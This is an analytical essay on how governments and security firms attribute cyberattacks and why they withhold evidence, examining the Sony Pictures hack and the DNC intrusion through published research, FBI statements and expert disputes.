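# Contested Attribution of Cyberattacks and Secret Evidence: Sony, the Democratic National Committee, NotPetya and Claimed AI Incidents

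## How investigators decide who was behind a cyberattack, and why the proof stays secret

In computer security, attribution means deciding who carried out a cyberattack, and public attribution means announcing the conclusion. In 2021 the German foreign ministry held Russia responsible for Ghostwriter, a hacking campaign against members of the federal and state parliaments, and demanded that it stop immediately. The ministry cited "reliable findings" but did not say what they were, so nobody outside the government could check the claim. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 such statements, including this one. The United States issued 109 of them, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. Only some mention evidence of any kind, and only a few give the government's level of confidence. Much of the argument over the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures,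 the Democratic Party emails stolen in 2016 and the 2017 NotPetya attack comes from this gap between the conclusion a government announces and the evidence it publishes.

Attributing a cyberattack involves three questions: which machine the attack came from, which person or group controlled that machine, and which state, if any, gave the order. Answering one does not answer the next. Attackers hijack computers without the owners noticing, so a correctly traced machine may belong to a bystander. A group is often no more than a label. In *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, Robert M. Lee explains that analysts invent names such as Sandworm for sets of similar intrusions. He reserves "true attribution" for naming the person, organisation or state. On the state's role, Rupp and Paulus cite a scale by the researcher Jason Healey that distinguishes attacks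 a state ordered, attacks it carried out itself and attacks by rogue members of its own forces.

Investigators can agree on which state was behind an attack and still disagree about which unit or person was responsible. In January 2022, a wiper (malicious software that destroys data) called WhisperGate hit Ukrainian government bodies. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) retraces the investigation. The security companies agreed on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but not on the unit. ESET attributed the attack, with varying confidence, to Sandworm, which is the GRU's Unit 74455. CrowdStrike saw a resemblance to Sandworm's earlier work, and Microsoft tracked a separate group. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged five members of Unit 29155, until then better known for poisonings and sabotage than for hacking, along with a young civilian,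 Amin Stigal. In 2025, the news outlet The Insider reported that Stigal's father had really run the campaigns.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Code is the evidence outsiders can check best. Attackers leave their software on the victim's machines, and anyone who obtains a copy can take it apart or compute its hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same as long as the file does. Shared code can show that two attacks have the same author, or at least the same supplier. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, give the example of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying tool. The two shared key modules that were not in general circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. This method works only for rare code. Adamov and Carlsson list hacking tools, including Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, that many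 different groups use. An attacker can also deliberately copy someone else's code. Even a sound match only links one attack to another, so investigators still have to determine who was behind the earlier one.

Attackers also reuse servers, internet addresses and domain names to save effort, which links their operations. Together with file fingerprints, these are the usual indicators of compromise, the technical traces that any organisation can look for in its own records. A hijacked server leads to its innocent owner, but a rented one may have registration records that help identify the attacker. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, used such records to trace an attacker with the handle "cpyy". They connected the handle to a Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". The military hats and buildings in the pictures led Hartley to an address in Shanghai,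 the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this chain of evidence convincing, though they note that two other firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, are more sceptical of research into online personas.

Investigators can easily collect clues about an attacker's working hours and language, but attackers can easily fake them. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers, American prosecutors pointed out that the group's control infrastructure went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the code of a spying program, Careto. But anyone can reset a clock or paste in foreign slang, and a time zone covers many countries. The WhisperGate attackers left messages partly in Polish to pass for Polish hackers. An attack made to look like someone else's work is called a false flag. The GRU went further with the forged clues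 in Olympic Destroyer, its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Outsiders who have the file can confirm that it contains a clue, but not that the clue is genuine.

The choice of victims also narrows the list of suspects. The code used in one operation, Ouroboros, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which are of little use to a credit-card thief. Anyone can follow this reasoning because it needs no secret evidence, but prejudice can easily distort it. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists hacked the state oil company, then assume that Tehran ordered the attack, which their evidence does not support. A third party might also choose a victim with a well-known enemy so that the enemy gets blamed.

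Investigators can only infer from forensic traces who gave the order. More direct evidence comes from intelligence, such as an intercepted call or email between the people who planned an operation, which can bear directly on which state was responsible. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources open to an investigation its aperture. They give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators could blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they added intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they used to check for recently installed communications equipment. Intercepts can mislead, because speakers may boast or suspect that someone is listening, and a fragment may mean something different in context. The public normally doesn't get the recording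 or its context.

Access to the attacker's own network provides still stronger evidence, because investigators can watch the work as it happens or read the attacker's records of it. Agencies have obvious reasons to keep such access secret, and one of the few public instances came from journalists. According to Adamov and Carlsson, in May 2025 The Insider obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server and published details of who belonged to Unit 29155's hacking team, which had existed since 2012 and had used false flags in its disinformation campaigns. However, an owner or an intruder can edit logs, and readers have to trust whoever vouches for their origin.

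Human sources, such as informants and defectors, may know who approved an attack and other things that computer logs don't record. They may also lie for money, or repeat in good faith what their superiors wanted them to believe. Their evidence is the hardest to share, because revealing it can get them killed.

Investigators combine clues. In the SolarWinds case of 2020, attackers got into American government agencies by hiding malware in updates of widely used network software. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024) list the clues that led analysts to the Russian group APT29, which were similarities to its earlier code, the control servers, months of patient, quiet work inside the networks, and the choice of victims. The patience and the victims would have fit more than one capable spy service, so the analysts must have relied heavily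 on the code similarities. Several clues together are stronger evidence than any one alone, but only if they are independent of each other, and a forger who copies a rival's code will probably copy its habits as well.

### Rid and Buchanan's model

If no single clue settles who was responsible, attribution is a judgement, and Rid and Buchanan tried to describe how to make a good one. They divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, technicians ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, analysts ask what kind of operation it was. They combine the forensic findings with intelligence and political context, and test competing explanations against each other. At the strategic level, senior officials ask who was responsible and why. Their job includes challenging the draft answer, if necessary by having a second team review the whole case. Information passes between the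 levels in both directions, so a tip from a spy can send the technicians looking for traces they had missed.

As investigators move beyond the technical details, their questions get broader and the evidence gets thinner. They can learn from the files how the intruders got in, but they rarely find a motive there, however much forensic detail they collect. This is why Rid and Buchanan say that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that a government decides how much time and money to spend on the question and when the answer is good enough to act on. WhisperGate does not quite fit the pattern they describe, because it was easier to tell which state was responsible than which unit. Russia was about to invade Ukraine, so investigators could identify the state from the context when they could not from the code.

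Communication is the last stage of Rid and Buchanan's model and the most disputed part of their argument. They claim that publishing detail makes the accuser more credible, lets outsiders improve the attribution and helps other organisations defend themselves. To support the point about credibility, they contrast two American accusations. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly linking the two. The May 2014 indictment of the five Chinese officers gave the names of the victims, the nature of the stolen data and the times of the thefts.

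This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the article's own account the indictment gave very few forensic details, fewer than the security company Mandiant had published about the same Chinese unit fifteen months before, and nobody measured whether the public believed it more. Egloff (2020) draws the opposite lesson from the Sony case in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. He argues that the evidence the American government declassified weakened its claim, because it gave other commentators specific data that they could explain in other ways. In the later cases of the Democratic Party and NotPetya, governments could build on what private companies had already found and on their own reputation for capable signals intelligence.

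The two positions differ less than they seem to. Egloff also observes that there is more room for doubt when the disclosed evidence leads less clearly to the conclusion. This criticism applies to partial disclosure, and a fuller release might well have the effect Rid and Buchanan expect. Neither work tested how disclosure affects readers' beliefs, which would require survey experiments.

### What "high confidence" means

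Since attribution comes in degrees, Rid and Buchanan want accusers to say how sure they are. When American agencies do this, they rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on how well the sources support the judgement. Rupp and Paulus quote the definitions in a 2018 guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. High confidence requires a case "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but significant gaps remain.

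These ratings measure how well supported an estimate is, though it is easy to read them as probabilities, with "high" meaning something like 90 per cent. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that it will land heads half the time. An investigator relying on one informant may think it very likely that a certain unit was responsible but have low confidence in that estimate, because a single lie would overturn it. Investigators use other words for likelihood, such as "probable" or "almost certain". The confusion is understandable because the guide's own definitions borrow from the courtroom and from the counting of majorities, and Rupp and Paulus put both scales under the heading "estimative probability".

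Percentages alone would not solve this problem. Adamov and Carlsson gave ChatGPT the technical traces of WhisperGate and asked for the five most probable culprits, with the likelihood of each. It gave Sandworm 80 per cent, APT29 70, and the last of the five, a North Korean group, 55. The five figures add up to 330 per cent, so they cannot be the chances that each group was the sole culprit.

### Why agencies withhold the evidence

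Agencies say they withhold evidence to protect "sources and methods", meaning the people, intercepts and hacked systems from which they learn. If an agency publishes one sentence from an intercepted call, the people on the call learn that the line is unsafe and stop using it. The agency then loses every later conversation on that line, perhaps including the warning of the next attack. Hackers react quickly to exposure. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, according to Rid and Buchanan, and the Chinese unit that Mandiant exposed in 2013 stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level of activity until nearly 160 days after the report. Those groups were protecting their own hacking operations rather than reacting to a revealed wiretap, but they would probably abandon a tapped phone at least as quickly.

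Governments also consider precedent. Rupp and Paulus point out that if a state refers to its evidence in one accusation, it may oblige itself to accuse in future only when its evidence is similarly strong. Several states hold that international law does not require a government to show its evidence. The United States took that position in 2021, but added that accusers should, where feasible, publish enough for others to cross-check the allegation.

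Critics suspect that governments also use secrecy to hide weak cases, which outsiders cannot distinguish from protecting a source. Russian and Iranian diplomats have frequently called Western accusations "unsubstantiated", but they would say this whether or not the accusations were true. Politics also affects which accusations appear, and when. Rupp and Paulus write that states attribute attacks publicly only when it serves the national interest and brings a political benefit. This does not make any particular accusation false. Rid and Buchanan warn of a subtler danger inside government, where analysts and managers may lean towards the finding that everyone expects, and where politics can move faster than the investigation in a crisis. Secrecy makes the resulting mistakes harder to correct because it excludes the people most likely to notice them.

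### What the public record leaves out

A reader judging an accusation independently will probably compare it with earlier published cases. Egloff argues that those cases give a skewed picture. Attackers hide their tracks, and sometimes only they know that an attack took place. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputation or to avoid alerting an intruder. Threat-intelligence companies, the private firms that investigate intrusions and publish or sell what they find, see mainly what their technology and markets let them see. Most of them are in Western countries, and they rarely expose Western operations. A rich organisation can pay for an investigation, and a prominent political target may attract one because the case advertises the investigator's skill, but most other victims never get one. Governments then choose, for political reasons, which of their findings to release. In the examples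 that Rupp and Paulus give of American, German, Australian and Japanese accusations, the accused states are Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, but this list doesn't show how much hacking other states do. Russia and China have themselves publicly accused the American National Security Agency.

The skew also affects investigations, because analysts match each new attack against groups already described. Adamov and Carlsson trained eight statistical classifiers on the recorded habits of ten groups, all of which they list as Russian and state-sponsored, so no other group was a possible result. Given the traces of WhisperGate, five classifiers favoured Sandworm and three favoured Ember Bear, CrowdStrike's name for the hackers of Unit 29155.

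## Sony Pictures, 2014 to 2015

On 24 November 2014, wiper malware disabled a large part of the network at Sony Pictures Entertainment. Infected machines displayed a warning that the attackers would release company documents unless Sony met their demands by 11 p.m. that day. Over the next month, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace published films, internal documents and executives' emails. According to FCW's *FBI uses malware to ID North Korea as Sony culprit*, the leak totaled nearly 40 gigabytes by one count and included the salaries and Social Security numbers of thousands of employees.

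Suspicion fell on North Korea because Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Within days, the technology site Re/code reported that the studio was looking into a North Korean link. In *Did North Korea hack Sony?*, the specialist site North Korea Tech called the story compelling but "most likely not true". North Korea denied responsibility, though it praised the attackers and condemned Sony for making the film. The attackers hadn't mentioned the film. They began by demanding money, as the security reporter Brian Krebs pointed out on his blog, KrebsOnSecurity (2014), and didn't tell Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism" until 8 December.

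*US accuses North Korea of Sony hack* (Stumme, 2014) reported that on 16 December the hackers threatened attacks on cinemas that screened the film and invoked 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no intelligence of such a plot. But eWeek's *FBI Investigation Confirms North Korea Behind Sony Network Breach* reported that four large cinema chains refused to show the film, and Sony cancelled the release on 17 December. Two days later the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible for the hack. President Obama confirmed this the same day and promised to respond "proportionally". Sony then reversed its decision and released the film at Christmas.

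### The FBI's three grounds

The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect sources and methods, and that its conclusion rested "in part" on three findings. The wiper resembled earlier malware by North Korean actors in specific lines of code, encryption algorithms, deletion methods and compromised networks. Internet addresses associated with North Korean infrastructure had communicated with addresses written into the wiper's code. The tools resembled those North Korea had used in March 2013 against South Korean banks and broadcasters. Each finding only links the Sony attack to an earlier one. The statement contained no file fingerprint, address or log that a reader could check.

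Marc Rogers, head of security at the hacker conference DEF CON, answered the findings one by one. In *Why I *still* dont think it's likely that North Korea hacked Sony* (2014), he assumed that the FBI's finding about the code referred to two earlier wipers: Shamoon, which infected 30,000 machines at the Saudi state oil company in 2012, and DarkSeoul, from the South Korean attacks. He went through a list of parallels published by Kaspersky, several of which would fit many attackers. For example, Shamoon and the Sony wiper used the same commercially available disk driver, and in every case a previously unknown group claimed the attack. In The Daily Beast's *No, North Korea Didn't Hack Sony* (2014), he added that Shamoon's source code had leaked and that criminals now rent malware from one another. Robert Graham went further on the blog Errata Security (2014), writing that hackers share tools,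 hijacked machines and even members, so it was implausible that North Korea would develop its own malware from scratch.

This was a good objection to the evidence the FBI had published, but it did little to show that someone else was responsible. Hackers share a great deal of code, but that doesn't mean they had shared this code. The FBI claimed matches in particular lines and in the encryption, which could be the rare kind of match that tied Duqu to Stuxnet. However, it did not say which lines matched or whether they were already circulating among hackers, and Rogers could only guess which malware it meant.

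Someone had compiled the malware on a computer set to Korean. In *The Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea*, Rogers (2014) thought this made North Korea less likely to be responsible, because North Koreans use their own dialect. He also said that changing a computer's language setting is trivial. If so, the setting is not evidence for or against North Korean involvement.

Rogers's argument about the addresses rested on evidence that others could check. He listed seven addresses hard-coded in the malware, in Thailand, Poland, Italy, Bolivia, Singapore, Cyprus and the United States. All but the American one appeared to be public proxies, relay computers that anyone can use to hide where a connection comes from, and reputation services had already recorded them as sources of spam and malware. He concluded that they pointed to ordinary criminals. However, the FBI had claimed only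 that North Korean machines communicated with the relays, not that the relays were North Korean. Because a public relay has many users, one North Korean visit to it would prove little, but a connection just before the attackers sent their commands would prove a lot. The FBI gave no connection times, so Rogers's objection stood against the evidence it had published.

Graham wanted the FBI to publish the addresses, arguing that this would help antivirus companies, let outsiders see where the evidence pointed, and harm nobody. He was plainly right that publishing the hard-coded addresses would do no harm, since anyone with a copy of the malware could already read them. But publishing the North Korean addresses would have shown Pyongyang which machines the Americans were watching.

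Rogers dismissed the resemblance to the 2013 attacks on South Korea, arguing that it counted the code evidence twice. If the malware in the FBI's code comparison came from those attacks, he was right, and the word "separately" in the FBI's statement made the case look broader than it was. The resemblance was also evidence against North Korea only if North Korea had carried out the 2013 attacks. Officials in Seoul said it had, but Rogers cited the security company Symantec, which by his account had blamed a gang of South Korean hackers, possibly paid by North Korea.

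The evidence about the 2013 attack was stronger than he acknowledged. In a second post, KrebsOnSecurity (2014) described a report by the security company McAfee that traced the attack to a spying campaign running against South Korean targets since 2009. The spies' malware searched military networks for phrases such as "Operation Key Resolve", the name of a yearly exercise by American and South Korean forces. Few criminals would want files containing such phrases. Krebs also reproduced the picture that the attackers left on South Korean screens in 2013, which closely resembles the one Sony's employees saw. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because anyone who had read about the 2013 attack could have copied the picture.

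In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) called the FBI's evidence tenuous and easy to fake. He listed other possibilities, including pranksters who took up the film only after journalists had suggested it, and a North Korean government that took over a hack somebody else had started. He found it hard to believe that Washington would accuse a state so formally without believing the charge, but added that people could have said the same about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The doubters' best non-technical argument was that the hackers mentioned the film late, whereas a government trying to stop it might be expected to mention it from the start. But North Korea had already made vague threats of retaliation over *The Interview*, so the motive was older than the press speculation, and a demand for money would have been an easy way to disguise it.

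### Rival theories and the experts who backed the FBI

Rogers thought a disgruntled employee, perhaps a former one, was the most likely culprit. He argued that the malware contained internal server paths and passwords, and that an insider was the simplest explanation of how its author knew them. Schneier doubted this, because an insider would not have needed so many hacking tools.

Kurt Stammberger, a senior vice-president at the California security company Norse, told The Security Ledger (2014) that the company had identified six people directly involved in the attack, including a ten-year Sony veteran who lost her job in May 2014. Around nine researchers had started from the premise that insiders were best placed to carry out the attack, then searched the personnel files the attackers had leaked for people with a motive and the necessary skills. According to The Register (2014), Norse looked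 for former staff who had expressed anger about the layoffs, settled on a woman known only as "Lena", and said its data supported claims that she had joined online chats with hacktivists in Europe and Asia. It then connected a participant in the chats to a server where malware for the attack was compiled in July 2014.

A search confined to recently laid-off employees will almost always produce a suspect, guilty or not, because any large company that has just laid people off has angry former employees, some of them technically skilled. The server is the most concrete item, but on The Register's account the connection runs through someone in a chat room, which is far from showing that Lena helped to build the malware. Stammberger told eWeek's *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* that it was up to the FBI whether the data amounted to proof. He was less cautious in the Los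 Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014), where he said that Norse could find no indication of North Korea ordering, masterminding or funding the attack. According to Carrier Management (2014), Norse tracked malware with more than eight million honeypots, software traps that lure in hackers. These traps don't record who gave an order, so Norse was badly placed to find such an indication.

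Norse briefed the FBI on 29 December. The FBI refused to share its own data in return, according to Politico reporting relayed in emptywheel's *As FBI's Amerithrax Case Crumbles, Bureau Digs In on North Korea Claims* (2014). The next day, the FBI repeated its conclusion in a press statement quoted by The Washington Times (2014).

Norse had a commercial reason to contradict the FBI publicly. It sold services to government agencies, banks and technology companies, Stammberger's job was market development, and disputing the FBI's account of the year's most famous hack got the company into the national press. By January 2016 the business was failing. KrebsOnSecurity's *Sources* (2016) reported that month that Norse had laid off almost 30 per cent of its staff and then fired its chief executive. These troubles are not evidence against Norse's theory, which was already poorly supported.

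Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* recounts how Jeffrey Carr, whose company Taia Global also sold security research, blamed Russians. In 2015 Taia reported that Russian hackers were still inside Sony's networks, and argued that this cast doubt on the American attribution. Carr's source was a well-known Russian hacker who claimed to have done contract work for the Russian state. He supplied documents that he said came from Sony, which Carr tried to verify. Even if genuine, they would show only that a Russian had got into Sony's network or knew someone who had, and a badly defended company can have two sets of intruders at once. The source may also have had an interest in confusing the Americans. At the time, the Russian government was publicly siding with North Korea and criticising Washington for offering no direct proof.

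Other experts agreed with the FBI. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs that his firm had independently concluded, long before the announcement, that the attackers were North Korean. He based this on shared infrastructure and malware going back to 2006. People familiar with Sony's own investigation said that it had also linked the attackers to DarkSeoul. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist, explained why he found the government credible, and Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that the attack fitted North Korean politics. CrowdStrike had as much to gain from attention as Norse did, but its agreement showed that analysts could reach the FBI's conclusion without the FBI's secret evidence. It was not a second body of evidence, though, because CrowdStrike relied on the same kinds of code and infrastructure links that Rogers disputed. Alperovitch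 also complained that the sceptics had produced no evidence that it wasn't North Korea, an odd complaint given that they were asking the accuser for proof.

### Comey's speech at Fordham

On 7 January 2015 James Comey, the director of the FBI, again defended the attribution to North Korea, at a conference at Fordham University in New York. The Treasury had already imposed sanctions on the country. In *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat*, Comey (2015) said he had "very high confidence" in the attribution, and that the people who thought the FBI was wrong "don't have the facts that I have". He wanted to show the public as much of the FBI's reasoning as he could while revealing as little as possible to the attackers about how it knew.

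Comey offered some new evidence. He said the FBI's behavioural analysts had compared the writings of the Guardians of Peace with those from earlier North Korean attacks and concluded that the same people wrote both. A team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and also concluded that North Korea was responsible. The attackers nearly always used proxies to send their threatening emails and post their statements, but several times they forgot, or had a technical problem, and connected directly. This let the FBI see addresses that, in Comey's words, "were exclusively used by the North Koreans". The attackers cut the connection quickly each time.

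The comparison of writings has the same weakness as the December evidence, because it assumes that North Korea was behind the earlier attacks. Comey also quoted none of the texts. The search for other explanations is the kind of internal challenge that Rid and Buchanan's model calls for, but some people heard it described differently. In *Further Evidence Pointing to North Korea as Sony Hacker*, Schneier reprinted a press account in which the team had simulated the attack, and one of his readers dismissed the exercise as circular for that reason.

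The unmasked addresses were the best public evidence so far because they bore directly on who the attackers were. In a reply that Schneier also reprinted, Rogers doubted that professionals who hid so carefully would make a beginner's mistake. He asked why the FBI had not published the addresses if they were North Korean, and argued that the attackers, who had routed their traffic all over the world, might have routed it through North Korea as well. He also asked how the FBI knew that the emails came from the attackers, since the incriminating messages he had seen were on Pastebin, a site for posting text anonymously.

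Some of this criticism was weak. Professionals do make beginners' mistakes, and Comey had said that the slips occurred with online posts as well as emails. Hijacking a North Korean relay would also have been hard. A reader of Schneier's blog passed on an answer from the legal site Just Security that the country has very few internet connections and the government controls most of them. But Rogers's request for the addresses was reasonable. Other readers reasonably questioned the phrase "exclusively used by the North Koreans", which is not the same as "in North Korea". A machine in China could meet that description, and the value of the evidence would then depend on how the FBI knew that nobody else used it.

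Carr (2015), in *FBI Director Comey's Single Point Of Failure on Sony*, objected that the FBI was relying on data from the 2013 attack. He quoted a South Korean news report that a hacker had exposed an address for several minutes during that attack because of a technical problem. The earlier mistake makes Comey's account more believable, because the same group would have made it twice. But anyone planning to frame North Korea could have learned from the report which mistake to fake, although they would still have needed a North Korean connection to do so.

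### The reported access to North Korean networks

An agency that has watched an address for years might be able to establish that only North Koreans use it, but an outsider cannot. On the day of the FBI's December statement, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States could spy on North Korea through access to some of its computer systems. Schneier guessed the same month that the National Security Agency (NSA) might have intercepted phone calls about the plan, or even Kim's approval of it. He added in January that the NSA had admitted involvement in the investigation. Later that month, The New York Times reported, citing officials, that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks before the attack on Sony.

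If those reports are right, they explain why the government was much more certain than its published evidence justified. Officials could have seen where the hackers' connections began, and would then have needed the code similarities only as evidence they could cite in public. The reports would also explain why officials were reluctant to publish the IP addresses, since an exact list with times would have helped North Korea find the foothold. The Wall Street Journal noted that even a retaliatory cyberattack might have caused the United States to lose its ability to spy there.

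However, the articles relied on officials whom readers had to trust, much as they had to trust the FBI, and access to a network does not mean the Americans had a record of any particular order. The access also cannot have shown them the whole operation as it happened, or they would have known how the attackers got into Sony. Comey told his Fordham audience that investigators were still working that out. They suspected spear phishing, emails written to trick particular employees, sent as late as September 2014.

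### Did the published evidence help or hurt?

The dates count against part of Egloff's claim that the declassified evidence backfired, because some critics were already doubtful before the FBI released anything. North Korea Tech doubted the story in November. On 17 December Kim Zetter, who covered security for Wired, weighed the theories and favoured hacktivists, and Rogers published his insider theory the next day. The FBI's statement of 19 December gave the doubters something specific to criticise, and Rogers did so within two days.

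They objected most to the vagueness. Graham complained that the FBI gave no details, and Rogers kept asking which addresses it meant. Egloff writes that the FBI's generic language led some specialists to make sceptical statements. That fits Rid and Buchanan's view, that detail persuades, at least as well as it fits his own. But when Comey supplied more evidence, Rogers and Carr found new objections. Richard Bejtlich, a security expert whom Zetter interviewed, thought that nothing the FBI said would convince people whose real quarrel was with the government, and he called them "truthers". This was unfair to Rogers, because the FBI could have answered his question about the addresses but chose not to.

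Trust in the FBI seems to have mattered more than data on both sides. In *The Reason I (Mostly) Believe the FBI About the Sony Hack*, Miessler (2014) accepted that his fellow security professionals had fair points about the thin evidence. He believed the FBI anyway, and began his explanation with a story about a man who had held a top-secret clearance all his life. By contrast, the vulnerability researcher Brian Martin recalled in Vice's *The FBI Has Been Wrong About Hacks Against the US Before* that the FBI had once mistakenly blamed Iraq for an intrusion. Schneier may have become slightly less skeptical. He was "deeply skeptical" in December, but in a January headline he called Comey's disclosures further evidence pointing to North Korea, although a headline is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

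The Sony case is therefore a poor test of whether detailed evidence persuades people, because the FBI never provided it. In December the FBI described evidence about malware and relays and concluded that the North Korean government was responsible, which left sceptics plenty of room to dispute the link. In January it described evidence about who carried out the attack, but withheld the details outsiders needed to check it.

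By January 2015, the argument that only an insider could have known Sony's passwords and server names was already weak, since intruders who got in by September would have had about two months to collect them. Rogers himself had pointed out that Sony kept passwords in unprotected text files. Comey's unmasked addresses partly answered the complaint about public proxies, for readers who took his word for them. The public did not learn the name of anyone accused of carrying out the attack until the 2018 criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean. Even in 2018, Seth Rogen, who directed and starred in *The Interview*, said he still did not believe North Korea was behind the hack.

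## The Democratic National Committee intrusion, June 2016 to January 2017

On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, announced that hackers had broken into its network. CrowdStrike, a company the committee had hired, blamed two groups linked to Russian intelligence. The accusation came first from a company, unlike in the Sony case, where the government made the accusation and private companies argued over it. The US government took almost four months to repeat CrowdStrike's accusation in public.

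The FBI had noticed the break-in much earlier. According to CrowdStrike's (2020) timeline, an FBI agent contacted the committee's IT contractor on 25 September 2015 about suspicious activity on the network and mentioned "the Dukes", a nickname for Russian state hackers. The agent called again in October, November and December. The contractor first found an intruder on 28 April 2016, when somebody was opening several users' password vaults. Two days later the committee's lawyers contacted CrowdStrike, which studied the intruders for about six weeks and removed them between 10 and 13 June.

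### What CrowdStrike and the other firms examined

Dmitri Alperovitch, who had supported the FBI's attribution of the Sony attack, wrote CrowdStrike's report on the intrusion. He named the intruders as Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, which other companies call APT29 and APT28. Cozy Bear had been in the network since the summer of 2015 and Fancy Bear since April 2016. CrowdStrike found no sign that either group knew about the other, although they had broken into the same machines and stolen the same passwords. Alperovitch explained this by the rivalry between Russia's intelligence services, which seldom share information and sometimes undermine each other's operations. His explanation is plausible, but two unconnected intruders would have left the same traces, so attributing each group's intrusion required separate evidence.

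That evidence was mostly code. Cozy Bear used a program called SeaDaddy and a one-line script, hidden in a Windows management database, that opened an encrypted connection and downloaded more code. Fancy Bear used X-Agent, which can run commands, copy files and record keystrokes, and X-Tunnel, which carries commands to machines behind a network's outer boundary. The group also wiped event logs and reset the dates on files. Other tools, such as Mimikatz and RemCOM, were widely available. CrowdStrike's report ended with five file fingerprints and seven internet addresses, each labelled with the group and tool it belonged to.

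This was more than the FBI published about Sony. Anyone with a copy of one of the files could confirm that it was X-Agent, but not that it came from the DNC. They also had to rely on years of earlier research for the link between the group and the Russian state. Alperovitch wrote cautiously that both groups were "believed to be closely linked" to Russian intelligence, and that Fancy Bear's choice of victims "may indicate affiliation" with the GRU. On the radio two days later, in WSHU's *DNC Network Is Hacked; Trump Research Revealed* (2016), he said more simply that the intrusions were related to two Russian intelligence operations. The Christian Science Monitor noted that month that the Russian government denied any involvement.

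Other firms soon agreed with CrowdStrike, but they had seen only part of the evidence. According to ABC News, CrowdStrike itself brought in three companies to analyse parts of the malware. BetaNews reported that one of them, Fidelis Cybersecurity, worked from the malware and data such as file names, file sizes and internet addresses. eWeek's *More Security Firms Attribute DNC Server Breach to Russian Hackers* quotes Michael Buratowski of Fidelis, who wrote on 20 June, "we agree with CrowdStrike". In SC Magazine's *Guccifer 2.0 out*, he added that the samples fitted CrowdStrike's description and were complex in structure, like other advanced attackers' work he had seen. Mandiant, part of FireEye, also analysed samples and agreed.

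Fidelis could therefore check whether CrowdStrike had identified the malware correctly. It had to rely on CrowdStrike for where the files had been found, and complex code shows skill rather than nationality. Journalists overstated the agreement between the two firms. Neowin, for example, ran the headline *The Russian government hacked the DNC after all*, though Fidelis had compared code and had no evidence of who gave the orders. Two other firms looked at different material. SecureWorks studied Fancy Bear's targeting of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and ThreatConnect searched for further servers connected with the breach. Their work is better corroboration than Fidelis's because less of it depended on files CrowdStrike had chosen to share.

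### Guccifer 2.0

On 15 June, the day after CrowdStrike's report, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 opened a blog and claimed to have hacked the DNC alone. He thanked CrowdStrike for appreciating his skills and wrote that "it was easy, very easy". IBTimes UK reported that he posted more than 20 internal documents as proof, including the committee's file of research on Donald Trump. He later said he was a Romanian with no connection to the Russian government.

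The persona offered a rival culprit who could produce apparently stolen files on demand. Over the next few months it released more Democratic Party documents, some as exclusives for journalists, and kept denying any link with Russia. Each new batch gave the press a reason to mention the lone hacker again. In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff describes how the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT immediately reported both the documents and the claim about who had taken them.

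The documents could show that the blog's author had access to stolen files, much like the ones that Jeffrey Carr's Russian source offered in the Sony case, but not that he had worked alone. They also did not explain the malware of two other groups on the same network. A lone Romanian would have been a third intruder, and CrowdStrike had not reported one. The company stood by its findings the same day, though it was still examining the documents and did not yet call the blog Russian disinformation.

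Journalists and researchers then tested his story. SecurityWeek reported that the supposed Romanian did not seem to speak Romanian well in interviews. ThreatConnect traced him to a Russian VPN service, a relay that hides its customers' real addresses. His first post also contained a row of closing brackets, which Russian speakers often type as a smile. His poor Romanian was good evidence against his cover story, but it did not show that he was Russian. The other two clues are weak because anyone can rent a relay or type brackets. The better reason to suspect Russian intelligence was that he had the committee's files and appeared within a day to contradict the people who accused Russia.

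By late July, Egloff writes, security specialists and some journalists had concluded that Guccifer 2.0 was probably a front for Russian intelligence. Fidelis and ThreatConnect expected him to claim the next break-in, at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which raises money for the party's House candidates. Two years later, the Justice Department indicted twelve GRU officers over the DNC intrusion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of the Democratic National Committee*.

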